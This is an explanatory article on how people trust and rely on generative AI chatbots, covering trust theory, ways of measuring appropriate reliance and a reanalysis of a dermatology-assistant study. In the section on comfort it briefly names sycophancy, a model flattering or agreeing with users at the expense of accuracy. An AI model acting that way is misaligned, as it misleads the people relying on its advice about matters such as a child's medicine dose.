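# Users' trust in generative AI: perceived helpfulness, control, comfort and actual reliability

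## What trust, reliance and reliability mean

Generative AI models produce text, images or code in reply to a request. Through chatbots such as ChatGPT, people now ask them questions they used to put to a search engine, a colleague or a doctor. The answers are often right but sometimes wrong, and wrong answers can read as smoothly as right ones, so every user has to decide, knowingly or not, how far to accept them. Long before chatbots became common, researchers studied the same decision among pilots and factory operators, who had to choose between manual and automatic control. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from that work, including separate definitions for words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech, above all trust, reliance and reliability.

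A father who has lost the leaflet for a children's painkiller might type his feverish child's weight into a chatbot and ask how much to give. His trust is an attitude, the degree to which he expects the answer to serve his purpose when he cannot be sure of it and a mistake could harm the child. His reliance is what he does with the answer, such as measuring out that dose. The chatbot's reliability is how often it gets the dose right on questions of this kind, which does not depend on whether he uses it. One correct answer does not show that the chatbot is reliable, since a system that errs one time in five still gets most answers right.

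Each of these can occur without the others. The father may suspect that the chatbot is guessing and use its figure anyway, because the child is getting worse and the pharmacy isn't answering the phone. Or he may feel sure of the figure and still wait for the pharmacist, because a ten-minute delay is less harmful than an overdose. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, cites many cases in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk looks high. There is less evidence so far that people rely on AI systems they do not trust. In one cross-cultural study, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

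Use is also a poor sign of trust for practical reasons. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* that people may use a system because it is convenient, their employer requires it, switching is a nuisance or they have no alternative.

People may also say "trust" when they mean reliance. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible chatbot answers. One respondent wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes raise the accuracy a person needs before acting, but they don't make the chatbot less accurate, so this respondent was probably using "trust" to describe reliance.

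### Lee and See's account

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Most of this research uses that definition or argues with it. The agent may be a person or a machine. Under this definition, someone who agrees with a machine is not trusting it if they already know the answer or have nothing to lose from a wrong one.

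Earlier researchers variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the risky act itself. Lee and See distinguished these using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, largely for a practical reason. Workload, confidence in one's own skill and the effort of switching a machine on also affect whether people use it, so a researcher who measures trust by counting how often people use a system measures all of these together. Questionnaires can also mix trust with other things. Everett and colleagues note that many trust scales also contain items such as "Is ChatGPT reliable?", which measure a belief about the system rather than an attitude towards it.

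Lee and See named three bases of trust in automation. Performance is the automation's record of achieving the user's goals. Process is how it works, including whether its methods suit the situation and whether the user can understand them. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether they intended it for the present use. The father might trust the chatbot because its earlier answers about medicines turned out right, because he can see that it has consulted the manufacturer's dosing table, or because a health service built it for worried parents. People also reason from one basis to another, for instance by inferring from a run of good answers that the method is sound. Trust tends to be fragile if it has only one basis, but having several can help it survive a bad result.

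Lee and See judged whether trust is appropriate by comparing it with what the machine can actually do. Calibration is how closely the two match. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system (functional specificity) and the right moment (temporal specificity).

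In an invented example, a chatbot is right on 95% of questions about doses by weight and 65% of questions about whether two medicines are safe together, and people ask both kinds equally often. Four users have different expectations of how often it will be right. Treating trust as an expected percentage is a simplification, but a useful one.

| User | Expects on doses (actual 95%) | Expects on combinations (actual 65%) | How the trust fits |
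|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | Right on average, no functional specificity |
| B | 82% | 78% | Separates the tasks, poor resolution |
| C | 75% | 45% | Good resolution, distrust on both tasks |
| D | 95% | 65% | Good on every count |

User A is too wary about doses and too trusting about combinations, but would look perfectly calibrated in a survey that asked about "the chatbot" in general. User D's trust fits the chatbot's accuracy now, but if the developer changes the model and accuracy on doses drops to 85%, his trust will be too high until he notices. Temporal specificity describes how soon trust follows such a change.

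Even D knows only the averages, so he expects about a third of the answers on combinations to be wrong but cannot tell which ones. Discernment is the ability to accept correct output and reject incorrect output case by case. A well-judged general readiness to accept output does not give a user this ability.

### Misuse and disuse

Lee and See were trying to explain failures that the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley of the engineering company Honeywell had named in 1997. They used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglect or underuse of it. They added "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for how well people will then perform, and leave the operator with whatever the machine cannot do.

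Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Disuse often begins with false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley traced to the base rate, meaning how common the fault is. Take an alarm that catches 99 of every 100 real faults and also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, 100,000 checks produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten signals a real fault. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will sooner or later ignore a real fault.

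Overreliance and underreliance are the present-day versions of misuse and disuse. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, or delegating a task the system does badly, when the user could have done better. So if the father follows a wrong figure, whether he has overrelied depends on what else he could have done at two in the morning. Underreliance means rejecting or avoiding help that would have improved the result. Overreliance and underreliance are behaviours, while overtrust and distrust are attitudes.

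Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Experimenters have found both this and the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer the algorithm's advice.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI at all. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. To trust someone is to depend on their good will, which makes betrayal possible. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will towards them. People can also keep relying after they stop trusting, as shoppers do when they buy food from the only local shop after someone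 has poisoned goods on its shelves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, which can disappoint its owner by breaking but cannot betray them. If a chatbot is like an alarm clock in this respect, users can rely on it and be disappointed by it, but the word "trust" does not apply. Everett and colleagues quote one critic who calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense".

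Good will may not be what separates trust from reliance, even between people. A patient can trust a surgeon's professionalism without supposing any personal warmth. The philosopher Katherine Hawley distinguished the two by commitment instead. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives her example of a person who counts on a friend to bring lunch. If the friend never undertook to bring any, the person is only relying on the friend. If the two eat together regularly and have discussed the next day's plans, a forgotten lunch calls for an apology. Other philosophers don't separate trust from reliance. On what the Stanford entry describes as risk-assessment views, to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, and nothing in that definition excludes a machine.

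*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020), the most developed reply from computer science, takes up Hawley's idea of commitment. It grants that an AI model has no intentions, but argues that people ascribe intentions to it and feel let down when it fails, so "reliance" in Baier's sense does not describe their attitude. The paper therefore defines trust in relation to a contract, meaning some stated behaviour that the user expects, such as giving correct doses. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. Users trust the model if they believe it is trustworthy in this sense and accept the risk that it is not.

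Their main distinction is between warranted trust, which is caused by the model's trustworthiness, and unwarranted trust, which has some other cause. To tell which kind a user has, researchers can measure the user's trust, make the model better or worse without telling them, and measure again. If their trust does not change, something other than the model's trustworthiness was causing it. Jacovi and Miller's example is a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together because both cost money, but the interface does not make the predictions any better. They cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

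This only partly answers Baier. It shifts the question from what the machine is to how the user regards it, and some evidence supports that shift. In a study that Everett and colleagues describe, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". But a user who expects good will from a chatbot expects something that, by Jacovi and Miller's own account, the chatbot does not have. Any intentions involved are the developer's, and trust in a developer is ordinary trust between people.

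In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen goes further and holds that we can trust objects. A climber who trusts a rope relies on it without questioning whether it is reliable, and climbers do speak of betrayal when a rope fails. A runner on churned-up ground has to rely on each step but keeps testing it, and so does not trust it. In this sense, the father trusts the chatbot if it never occurs to him to check. This kind of trust is narrower than the attitude Lee and See describe, and perhaps easier to observe, because one can watch whether people check.

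This argument matters little when comparing users' expectations with a system's record, because Lee and See's definition of trust doesn't require good will and so Baier's objection doesn't affect it. But calibration doesn't show whether trust is warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes explicit that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. The father may trust the chatbot because its answer has a tidy layout, and the chatbot may happen to be as reliable as he thinks. His trust is then well calibrated by luck, and it won't change if next month's model is worse.

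### Why a chatbot is harder to judge than an autopilot

An autopilot does a limited number of things, in named modes that a trained pilot can tell apart, so the pilot can trust each function to a different degree (functional specificity). A chatbot handles a recipe, a tax question and a dose of medicine through the same text box and in the same fluent voice, and nothing shows the user which tasks it does well and which it does badly. The developer's stated purpose gives users little guidance either, because a general assistant is offered with few uses ruled out. Lai and colleagues list further differences from older automation: open-ended dialogue, output that depends partly on chance, and little view of where a claim comes from. Ryser and colleagues warn that coherent language and a confident tone create an illusion of competence.

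An overall score is also a weak guide when accuracy varies from task to task. Jacovi and Miller imagine a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups, that is right exactly half the time, no better than a coin toss. If its errors fall mostly on one recognisable kind of case, a user who knows this can still do well by following it on the rest. A chatbot whose right and wrong answers look alike does not give users a visible pattern of errors to use in this way.

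The trust people report in surveys also varies with the task. In a global survey of 48,340 people that Everett and colleagues cite, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, and they trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI. The father's chatbot is both generative AI and AI in healthcare, so it is hard to say which attitude he would bring to it.

Users' trust can also become outdated when a model changes. The psychologist Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and Miller quote, wrote that after every upgrade to his word processor, his trust in many functions became "tentative and skeptical". Hoffman knew about the upgrades, but chatbot users may not, because a developer can replace the model without changing the chatbot's name or interface. Confidence based on the old model then leads to overreliance if the new one is worse, and caution becomes a reason for underreliance if it is better.

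Users could correct for all this if they regularly got feedback, meaning information from outside the conversation about whether an answer was correct. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* got it late, when the ship ran aground. The father may never get any, because a child's fever can come down after a dose that was somewhat too small, or after none.

### Helpfulness, control and comfort

When users cannot observe how reliable an AI system is, their reliance on it still depends partly on how helpful it seems, how much control they feel they have and how comfortable they are using it. None of these attitudes is a judgment of whether its answers are right.

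Perceived helpfulness is a user's judgement that the system makes the work easier or the result better. The father got a clear figure within seconds, which made his task easier whether or not the figure was right. Felt control is a user's sense of steering the system and being able to correct or stop it, as distinct from actual control. The father can retype the child's weight and see the dose change, but this corrects only the input and doesn't check the rule used to calculate the dose.

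Comfort is feeling at ease and unworried when using a system, confiding in it or leaving something to it. It is a perception that one's own situation is safe, and it is closest to trust as people ordinarily feel it. Baier observed in the later lecture *Trust* that trust has a special "feel", which people notice most when they walk from a friendly neighbourhood into a tense one. A chatbot's manner alone can produce that feeling. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A reply that praises the father's good sense may well calm him, but it does not change whether the dose is right.

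Researchers do not always separate these attitudes from trust. Among the questionnaires that Lai and colleagues compare, one includes helpfulness as a component of trust in a technology, another includes user control, and a measure of "emotional trust" includes emotional validation. A fourth measures helpfulness as a separate attribute of the system. A person who finds a chatbot helpful and kind can therefore score high on one trust scale and middling on another, while having the same expectation that its answers will be correct.

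## How to measure whether reliance is appropriate

Reliance is appropriate when a user accepts correct output and rejects incorrect output. To measure it, a researcher has to know what the user would have answered alone, what the AI system answered, and which was right. Most of the common measures capture only part of this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour and kept 22 of 729 search results. It left out several studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people changed their minds.

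### Trust questionnaires

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires, most often one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. It has twelve items, seven about trust and five about distrust. Researchers adapt it to AI by changing "the system is dependable" to "the artificial intelligence is dependable". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many later researchers reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all twelve.

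In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether trust and distrust in AI can be measured on a single scale. They had 1,485 people observe interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and fill in the questionnaire. The answers did not fit a single scale, but they did fit separate scales for trust and distrust. Combining the two into one average can therefore make mixed feelings look like indifference. On a seven-point scale, someone who marks 5 on every trust and distrust item averages about 4.2 after the distrust items are reverse-scored, while someone with no opinion who marks 4 throughout averages 4. The first person is both hopeful and wary, which can be a reasonable attitude to a chatbot that is usually right and occasionally badly wrong.

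Newer scales measure trust in large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues present one, the PT-LLM-8, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*. They tested it on 752 people in the United Kingdom who used one model often or depended on it. Respondents rate eight statements from 0 to 10, each beginning "I trust my primary LLM will". The statements cover accurate information, personal data, fairness, harmful content, performance across topics, explanations, use of feedback, and compliance with the law. Only one is directly about accuracy, so a user who rates accuracy 4 and everything else 9 still averages 8.4. Such users may be rare, because people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.90). The researchers compared scores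 with personality, self-rated competence and patterns of use, but not with whether people accepted wrong answers.

The ten-item scale that Lai and colleagues developed in China measures trust based on capability, responsiveness to the user and transparency. It also does not measure whether that trust is deserved. Scores rose with AI literacy and frequency of use, but neither shows that the trust was justified.

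People's self-reported reliance is also only loosely related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more.

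### Agreement, weight of advice and logs

Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported an agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matched the AI's. A high fraction isn't enough to establish that reliance was appropriate. If a user and a chatbot each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They will therefore agree on 68% even if the user never sees the chatbot's answers. Full agreement is just as ambiguous, because it could come from a user who copies everything or from an expert who checks every answer and finds them all correct.

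The switch fraction is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. It leaves out agreement by coincidence, but it counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong.

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

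If a father guesses that his child needs 4 ml of a medicine, a chatbot answers 8 ml and he gives 6 ml, the weight of advice is 0.5, because he moved halfway from his guess to the chatbot's answer. The weight measures only how much the advice influenced him, so it would be 0.5 whether the correct dose was 4 ml or 8 ml. It is undefined when the first guess equals the advice.

Software logs can record whether a user opened a source, how long they waited before accepting an answer and whether they pasted it unchanged. This means researchers don't have to rely on people's descriptions of their own habits. But a pasted paragraph may be a draft that the user rewrites in another program, and a user who opens no sources may already know the subject or be checking the answer in a book. Logs also don't show whether the answer was right unless someone grades it.

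### Two rates instead of one

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure that removes agreement by coincidence and takes correctness into account. Each participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use this two-step procedure. Schemmer and colleagues then set aside every case in which the first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell from such a case whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. From the remaining cases they calculate two rates:

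- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person adopts the advice, out of those where the person was first wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was first right and the advice was wrong.

A perfect user would score 100% on both. Low relative AI reliance indicates underreliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates overreliance.

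In their own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with or without highlighted words that explained the AI's verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was right exactly half the time. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. With explanations, the figures were 38.9% and 69.5%. Only the rise in relative AI reliance was statistically significant, and only barely. Average trust on a seven-point questionnaire was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so a researcher using only the questionnaire would have concluded that explanations made no difference.

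Keeping the rates separate also reveals trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case. People therefore followed more of the AI's good advice, but also more of its bad advice.

### The CORA study

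A recent medical experiment gives enough detail to calculate both rates. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. It searches a library of guidelines, textbook passages and case reports, and repeats the search up to twice if the results seem insufficient. A language model then answers from the ten best passages.

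They first tested CORA without physicians, on the questions for which the search had found enough material, a little under half of the total. On examination questions, searching raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, the weakest of five language models, from 76.9% to 85.5%, and that of GPT-5, the strongest, from 92.7% to 93.0%. The gains were larger on open-ended questions from case reports published after the models' training had ended, where Gemma 3 rose from 37.5% to 60.2% and GPT-5 from 77.1% to 80.5%.

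The experiment with physicians used Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could run on its own computers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original choice. They saw the relevant sentences highlighted in each passage, but not the name of the guideline or textbook it came from. Nobody told them whether an answer was correct.

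Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published counts allow a full breakdown by subtraction:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
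| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 | 128 |

Relative AI reliance was 110 out of 171, or 64.3%. Relative self-reliance was 31 out of 48, or 64.6%. Neither rate includes the other 517 decisions. The physician and CORA were both right in 473 of those, so they agreed on at least 64% of all decisions before any advice appeared.

In all, physicians gave up 23 right answers, but only 17 of those were failures of self-reliance. In the other six cases, CORA had given the same correct answer as the physician, who changed it anyway. The physicians may have slipped, had second thoughts or misread a passage, but they were not deferring to wrong advice. Dividing 23 by 48 would therefore overstate the physicians' deference.

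Every physician took a second look at every question, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. The table gives some reason to doubt that this explains much, because none of the 44 decisions where physician and CORA were both wrong ended in the right answer. However, CORA's wrong answer may itself have discouraged physicians from finding the right one. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without CORA, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from thinking again.

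Chanda and colleagues place the physicians in the "appropriate reliance" quadrant of a chart because both rates were above one half. Schemmer and colleagues, who devised the rates, apply that label only when the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The physicians did not meet this stricter condition, since their accuracy was 82.6% and CORA's was 87.5% (644 of 736 decisions).

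The rates differed greatly depending on whether a physician had judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| | Saw a supporting citation | Saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right first answer against incorrect advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The ratings gave some indication of whether CORA was right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority thought the passages supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when physicians saw support for a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. A log of checking would have recorded that these physicians checked every passage, because the software did not let anyone continue without rating them all.

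The figures for self-reliance are based on 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53% for the cases with perceived support and from 79% to 100% for those without. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Its cause is uncertain too. The researchers did not assign support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already partly persuaded by it may have rated the passages more generously. A hard question could also lead to both a misleading passage and a shaky first answer. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is observational, but they also write that displaying the citations made wrong answers look well founded. Testing that claim would require an experiment that randomly varies the citations or source labels and includes a group that sees none.

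### Readiness to accept and discernment

The two rates can also help to separate discernment from a general readiness to accept advice. Someone who accepts the AI's answer in a random 60% of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of about 60% and a relative self-reliance of about 40%. The two rates add up to about 100% for anyone who accepts answers at random, however often they accept them. The amount by which a real user's total exceeds 100% is therefore a rough measure of discernment.

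The total is 129% for the physicians using CORA but only 101.5% for the people judging hotel reviews without explanations, because they followed 29.6% of the correct advice and 28.1% of the incorrect advice. The high self-reliance in the hotel-review group seems to reflect a general reluctance to change their answers. Schemmer and colleagues instead took it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

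Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well observers pick out a faint signal from noise, makes the same separation more formally. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. The hit rate H is the share of correct advice that people follow, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of incorrect advice that they follow. Two quantities come out of these:

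- d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures discernment. Zero means none.
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] measures reluctance. A positive value means that a person tends to reject advice, and a negative value means that they tend to accept it.

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The table gives d′ and c, calculated from the published rates.

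| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, no explanations | 29.6% | 28.1% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Hotel reviews, with explanations | 38.9% | 30.5% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ten data sets (Berger and colleagues) | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| CORA, all disagreements | 64.3% | 35.4% | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| CORA, supporting citation seen | 76.9% | 65.2% | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| CORA, no supporting citation seen | 34.0% | 8.0% | 0.99 | 0.91 |

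Berger and colleagues' ten data sets cover over 41,000 decisions in medical diagnosis, misinformation, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. They concluded that people discriminate poorly between good and bad advice and also take too little of it. The best level of readiness to take advice depends on who is more accurate, so c should be near zero if the person and the AI are equally accurate and negative if the AI is more accurate. The physicians' overall c of zero was therefore too cautious, since the system was right 87.5% of the time and they were right 70.8% of the time.

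In the CORA results, perceived support went with a shift in readiness from clearly reluctant to clearly willing. Discernment also appears to fall, from 0.99 to 0.34, but that comparison is fragile because the 8% in the last row is two decisions out of 25. If five physicians had given way instead of two, d′ would have been 0.43 rather than 0.99. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction for small counts, which adds one half to each count of hits or false alarms and one to each total. The correction changes the two values to 0.90 and 0.35 but cannot make up for the missing data.

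A more basic problem with applying the theory here is that H comes from questions the physician first got wrong, and F from questions the physician first got right. People are often more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so someone who follows the AI's advice whenever they feel unsure, without assessing it, could have a d′ well above zero. That habit is useful, but it reflects knowledge of their own limits rather than an ability to judge the AI. Comparing cases in which people were equally confident beforehand would help to separate the two.

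How ready a person should be to accept output also depends on what mistakes cost. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* the task is to find errors in AI-assisted work, so a hit is an error corrected and a false alarm is a true statement changed. A checker should change a statement when the evidence of an error, expressed as a likelihood ratio, exceeds this threshold:

(share of true statements / share of errors) × (value of leaving a true statement + cost of changing one) / (value of correcting an error + cost of missing one)

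Suppose one statement in ten is wrong and only the harm from mistakes matters. If missing an error is as harmful as changing a true statement, the threshold is 9, so the checker should change a statement only if it looks at least nine times as typical of errors as of true statements. If missing an error is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1. The same light checking could therefore be sensible for a party invitation but careless for a prescription, where a missed error can do much more harm.

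A single combined score again mixes readiness with discernment. When most advice is correct, the score can rise simply because people accept more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But people overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

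### How well could the user have done?

People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. Yet error analyses often suggest that they follow it too much, because the main loss comes from accepting wrong advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) trace this contradiction to a definition of reliance that does not distinguish between how often people accept advice and which advice they accept.

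Their solution is to compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who, in each case, chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's. They calculate four scores:

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of two fixed policies: always using the AI's answer or always using the person's.
- The benchmark, R, is what the ideal decision-maker would score on average using all the information in each case.
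- The restricted benchmark, Rᵐ, is what the ideal decision-maker would score if they had to accept the AI's answer as often as the real people did, but could still choose the best cases for it.
- B is what the real people scored.

The gap between R and Rᵐ is the reliance loss, which comes from accepting the AI's advice too often or too rarely overall. The gap between Rᵐ and B is the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the advice in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by R − R₀, the most that combining the person and the AI could add. They use "over-reliance" for an overall acceptance rate above the ideal one, so accepting a single wrong answer does not by itself count.

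Chanda and colleagues did not do this analysis, but their counts are enough for a rough version. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. Always following CORA would have given 171 right answers, and always choosing the right answer would have given 219. The physicians got 141. They gave up their own answer for CORA's 127 times, assuming that they switched to CORA's answer all 17 times they abandoned a right one. If they had switched just as often, but only to correct answers, they would have got 175, which is the 127 corrected answers plus the 48 they already had right. By this estimate, they lost 44 answers by switching too rarely and 34 by switching in the wrong cases. Both losses are exaggerated, since no physician could have known in advance which answers were right. A physician with no way to tell which answer was right would have done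 best to follow CORA every time.

Guo and colleagues applied the full method to published experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from the American law school admission test and suspected that explanations caused overreliance. People accepted slightly too much advice, but nearly all of their loss in performance came from accepting it on the wrong questions, so telling them to be more sceptical in general would hardly have helped.

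In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time, compared with 51% for unaided people. Participants in every condition would have done better by always following the AI, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also having people's own answers. Such an experiment can show whether people defer to a more accurate AI, but it can hardly show whether they combine their knowledge with the AI's.

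The benchmark is hard to calculate for text tasks because almost every case is unique, so there are rarely identical cases from which to estimate how often the AI is right. The researchers therefore calculated an upper bound, which in effect assumes hindsight, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases together. Their conclusions held under both.

### When there is no correct answer

All measures of appropriate reliance need a known correct answer, and most also need a first answer from the user. Ordinary chatbot use often provides neither. For example, a parent may ask what dose to give because he has no idea, so he has no first answer to keep or abandon. Asking him to guess first would supply one, but it would also change the behaviour under study, because people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

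Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers developed measures of appropriate reliance mostly for classification, where advice is right or wrong and the user accepts or rejects it. Someone who asks a generative AI for a cover letter may keep two paragraphs, rewrite a third and drop the rest. One of the kept paragraphs may be well written but overstate the applicant's experience. Counting the whole letter as accepted or rejected, or as right or wrong, would miss which parts the applicant kept and whether those parts were accurate.

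Parts of such a text can still be scored against an answer key. The checking tasks in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* mix unsupported statements with true ones, so an examiner can count how many errors a person corrects and how many true statements they wrongly change. This method works for facts, but tone, emphasis and whether the letter suits the employer remain matters of judgement.

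*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no answer key. Researchers can still measure influence by giving randomly chosen groups opposite advice on the same dilemma and checking whether each group moves towards the advice it received. But without a correct answer, they can't count hits or false alarms, or tell from the result whether either group should have moved.

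## Perceived helpfulness and actual accuracy

Researchers can use an answer key to check whether users were right to rely on a chatbot, but users seldom have one. They usually know only whether the chatbot seemed to help. An answer can seem helpful without being accurate, but it is natural for users to rely on a chatbot's next answer because earlier ones seemed helpful.

### Davis's acceptance model

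In 1989 the information systems researcher Fred Davis proposed that people take up some computer programs and ignore others partly because of perceived usefulness, the degree to which a person believes a system would improve their performance at work. His questionnaire asked whether a program made the job quicker and easier, raised performance, productivity and effectiveness, and was useful overall. A second set of questions measured perceived ease of use, the belief that using the program would take little effort.

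Davis tested the questions on 152 users of four programs, including an email system and a graphics package. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a program and at 0.85 with how much they expected to use it. Perceived ease of use had weaker correlations, 0.45 and 0.59, and seemed to matter mainly because people saw easier programs as more useful. This became the technology acceptance model, in which perceived usefulness and ease of use shape a person's intention to use a system, and that intention leads to use.

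The model predicts whether people will use a program, but not whether they will use it correctly. None of the usefulness questions is about whether the output is right. That mattered less for the software of 1989, because someone who drew a chart could see whether it was the one they wanted. When people ask a chatbot for a fact, they cannot tell from the answer whether it is true. The model would therefore predict that a person who believes the answers help will keep using the chatbot, even if many of them are wrong.

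Trust also correlates with perceived expertise, which is close to perceived usefulness. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate ChatGPT on seven qualities and to say how far they trusted it. Perceived expertise had the strongest correlation with trust, at 0.55. In an analysis of all seven qualities together, only perceived expertise and a belief that ChatGPT met ethical standards remained statistically significant, and human-likeness contributed almost nothing. The study did not measure how often ChatGPT was right.

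The same students trusted ChatGPT most for summarising (3.05 out of 5) and coding (3.01), and least for finding references (2.19), a task for which it was known to invent sources. Yet trust in its references correlated more strongly with overall trust (0.31) than trust in it for any other task. Bouyzourn and Birch read this as a sign of automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of automated output. It could equally mean that students who had caught invented references rated ChatGPT lower on both questions. One postgraduate interviewed for the study had lost confidence in ChatGPT after looking up references that did not exist.

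### Effort, quality and feeling capable

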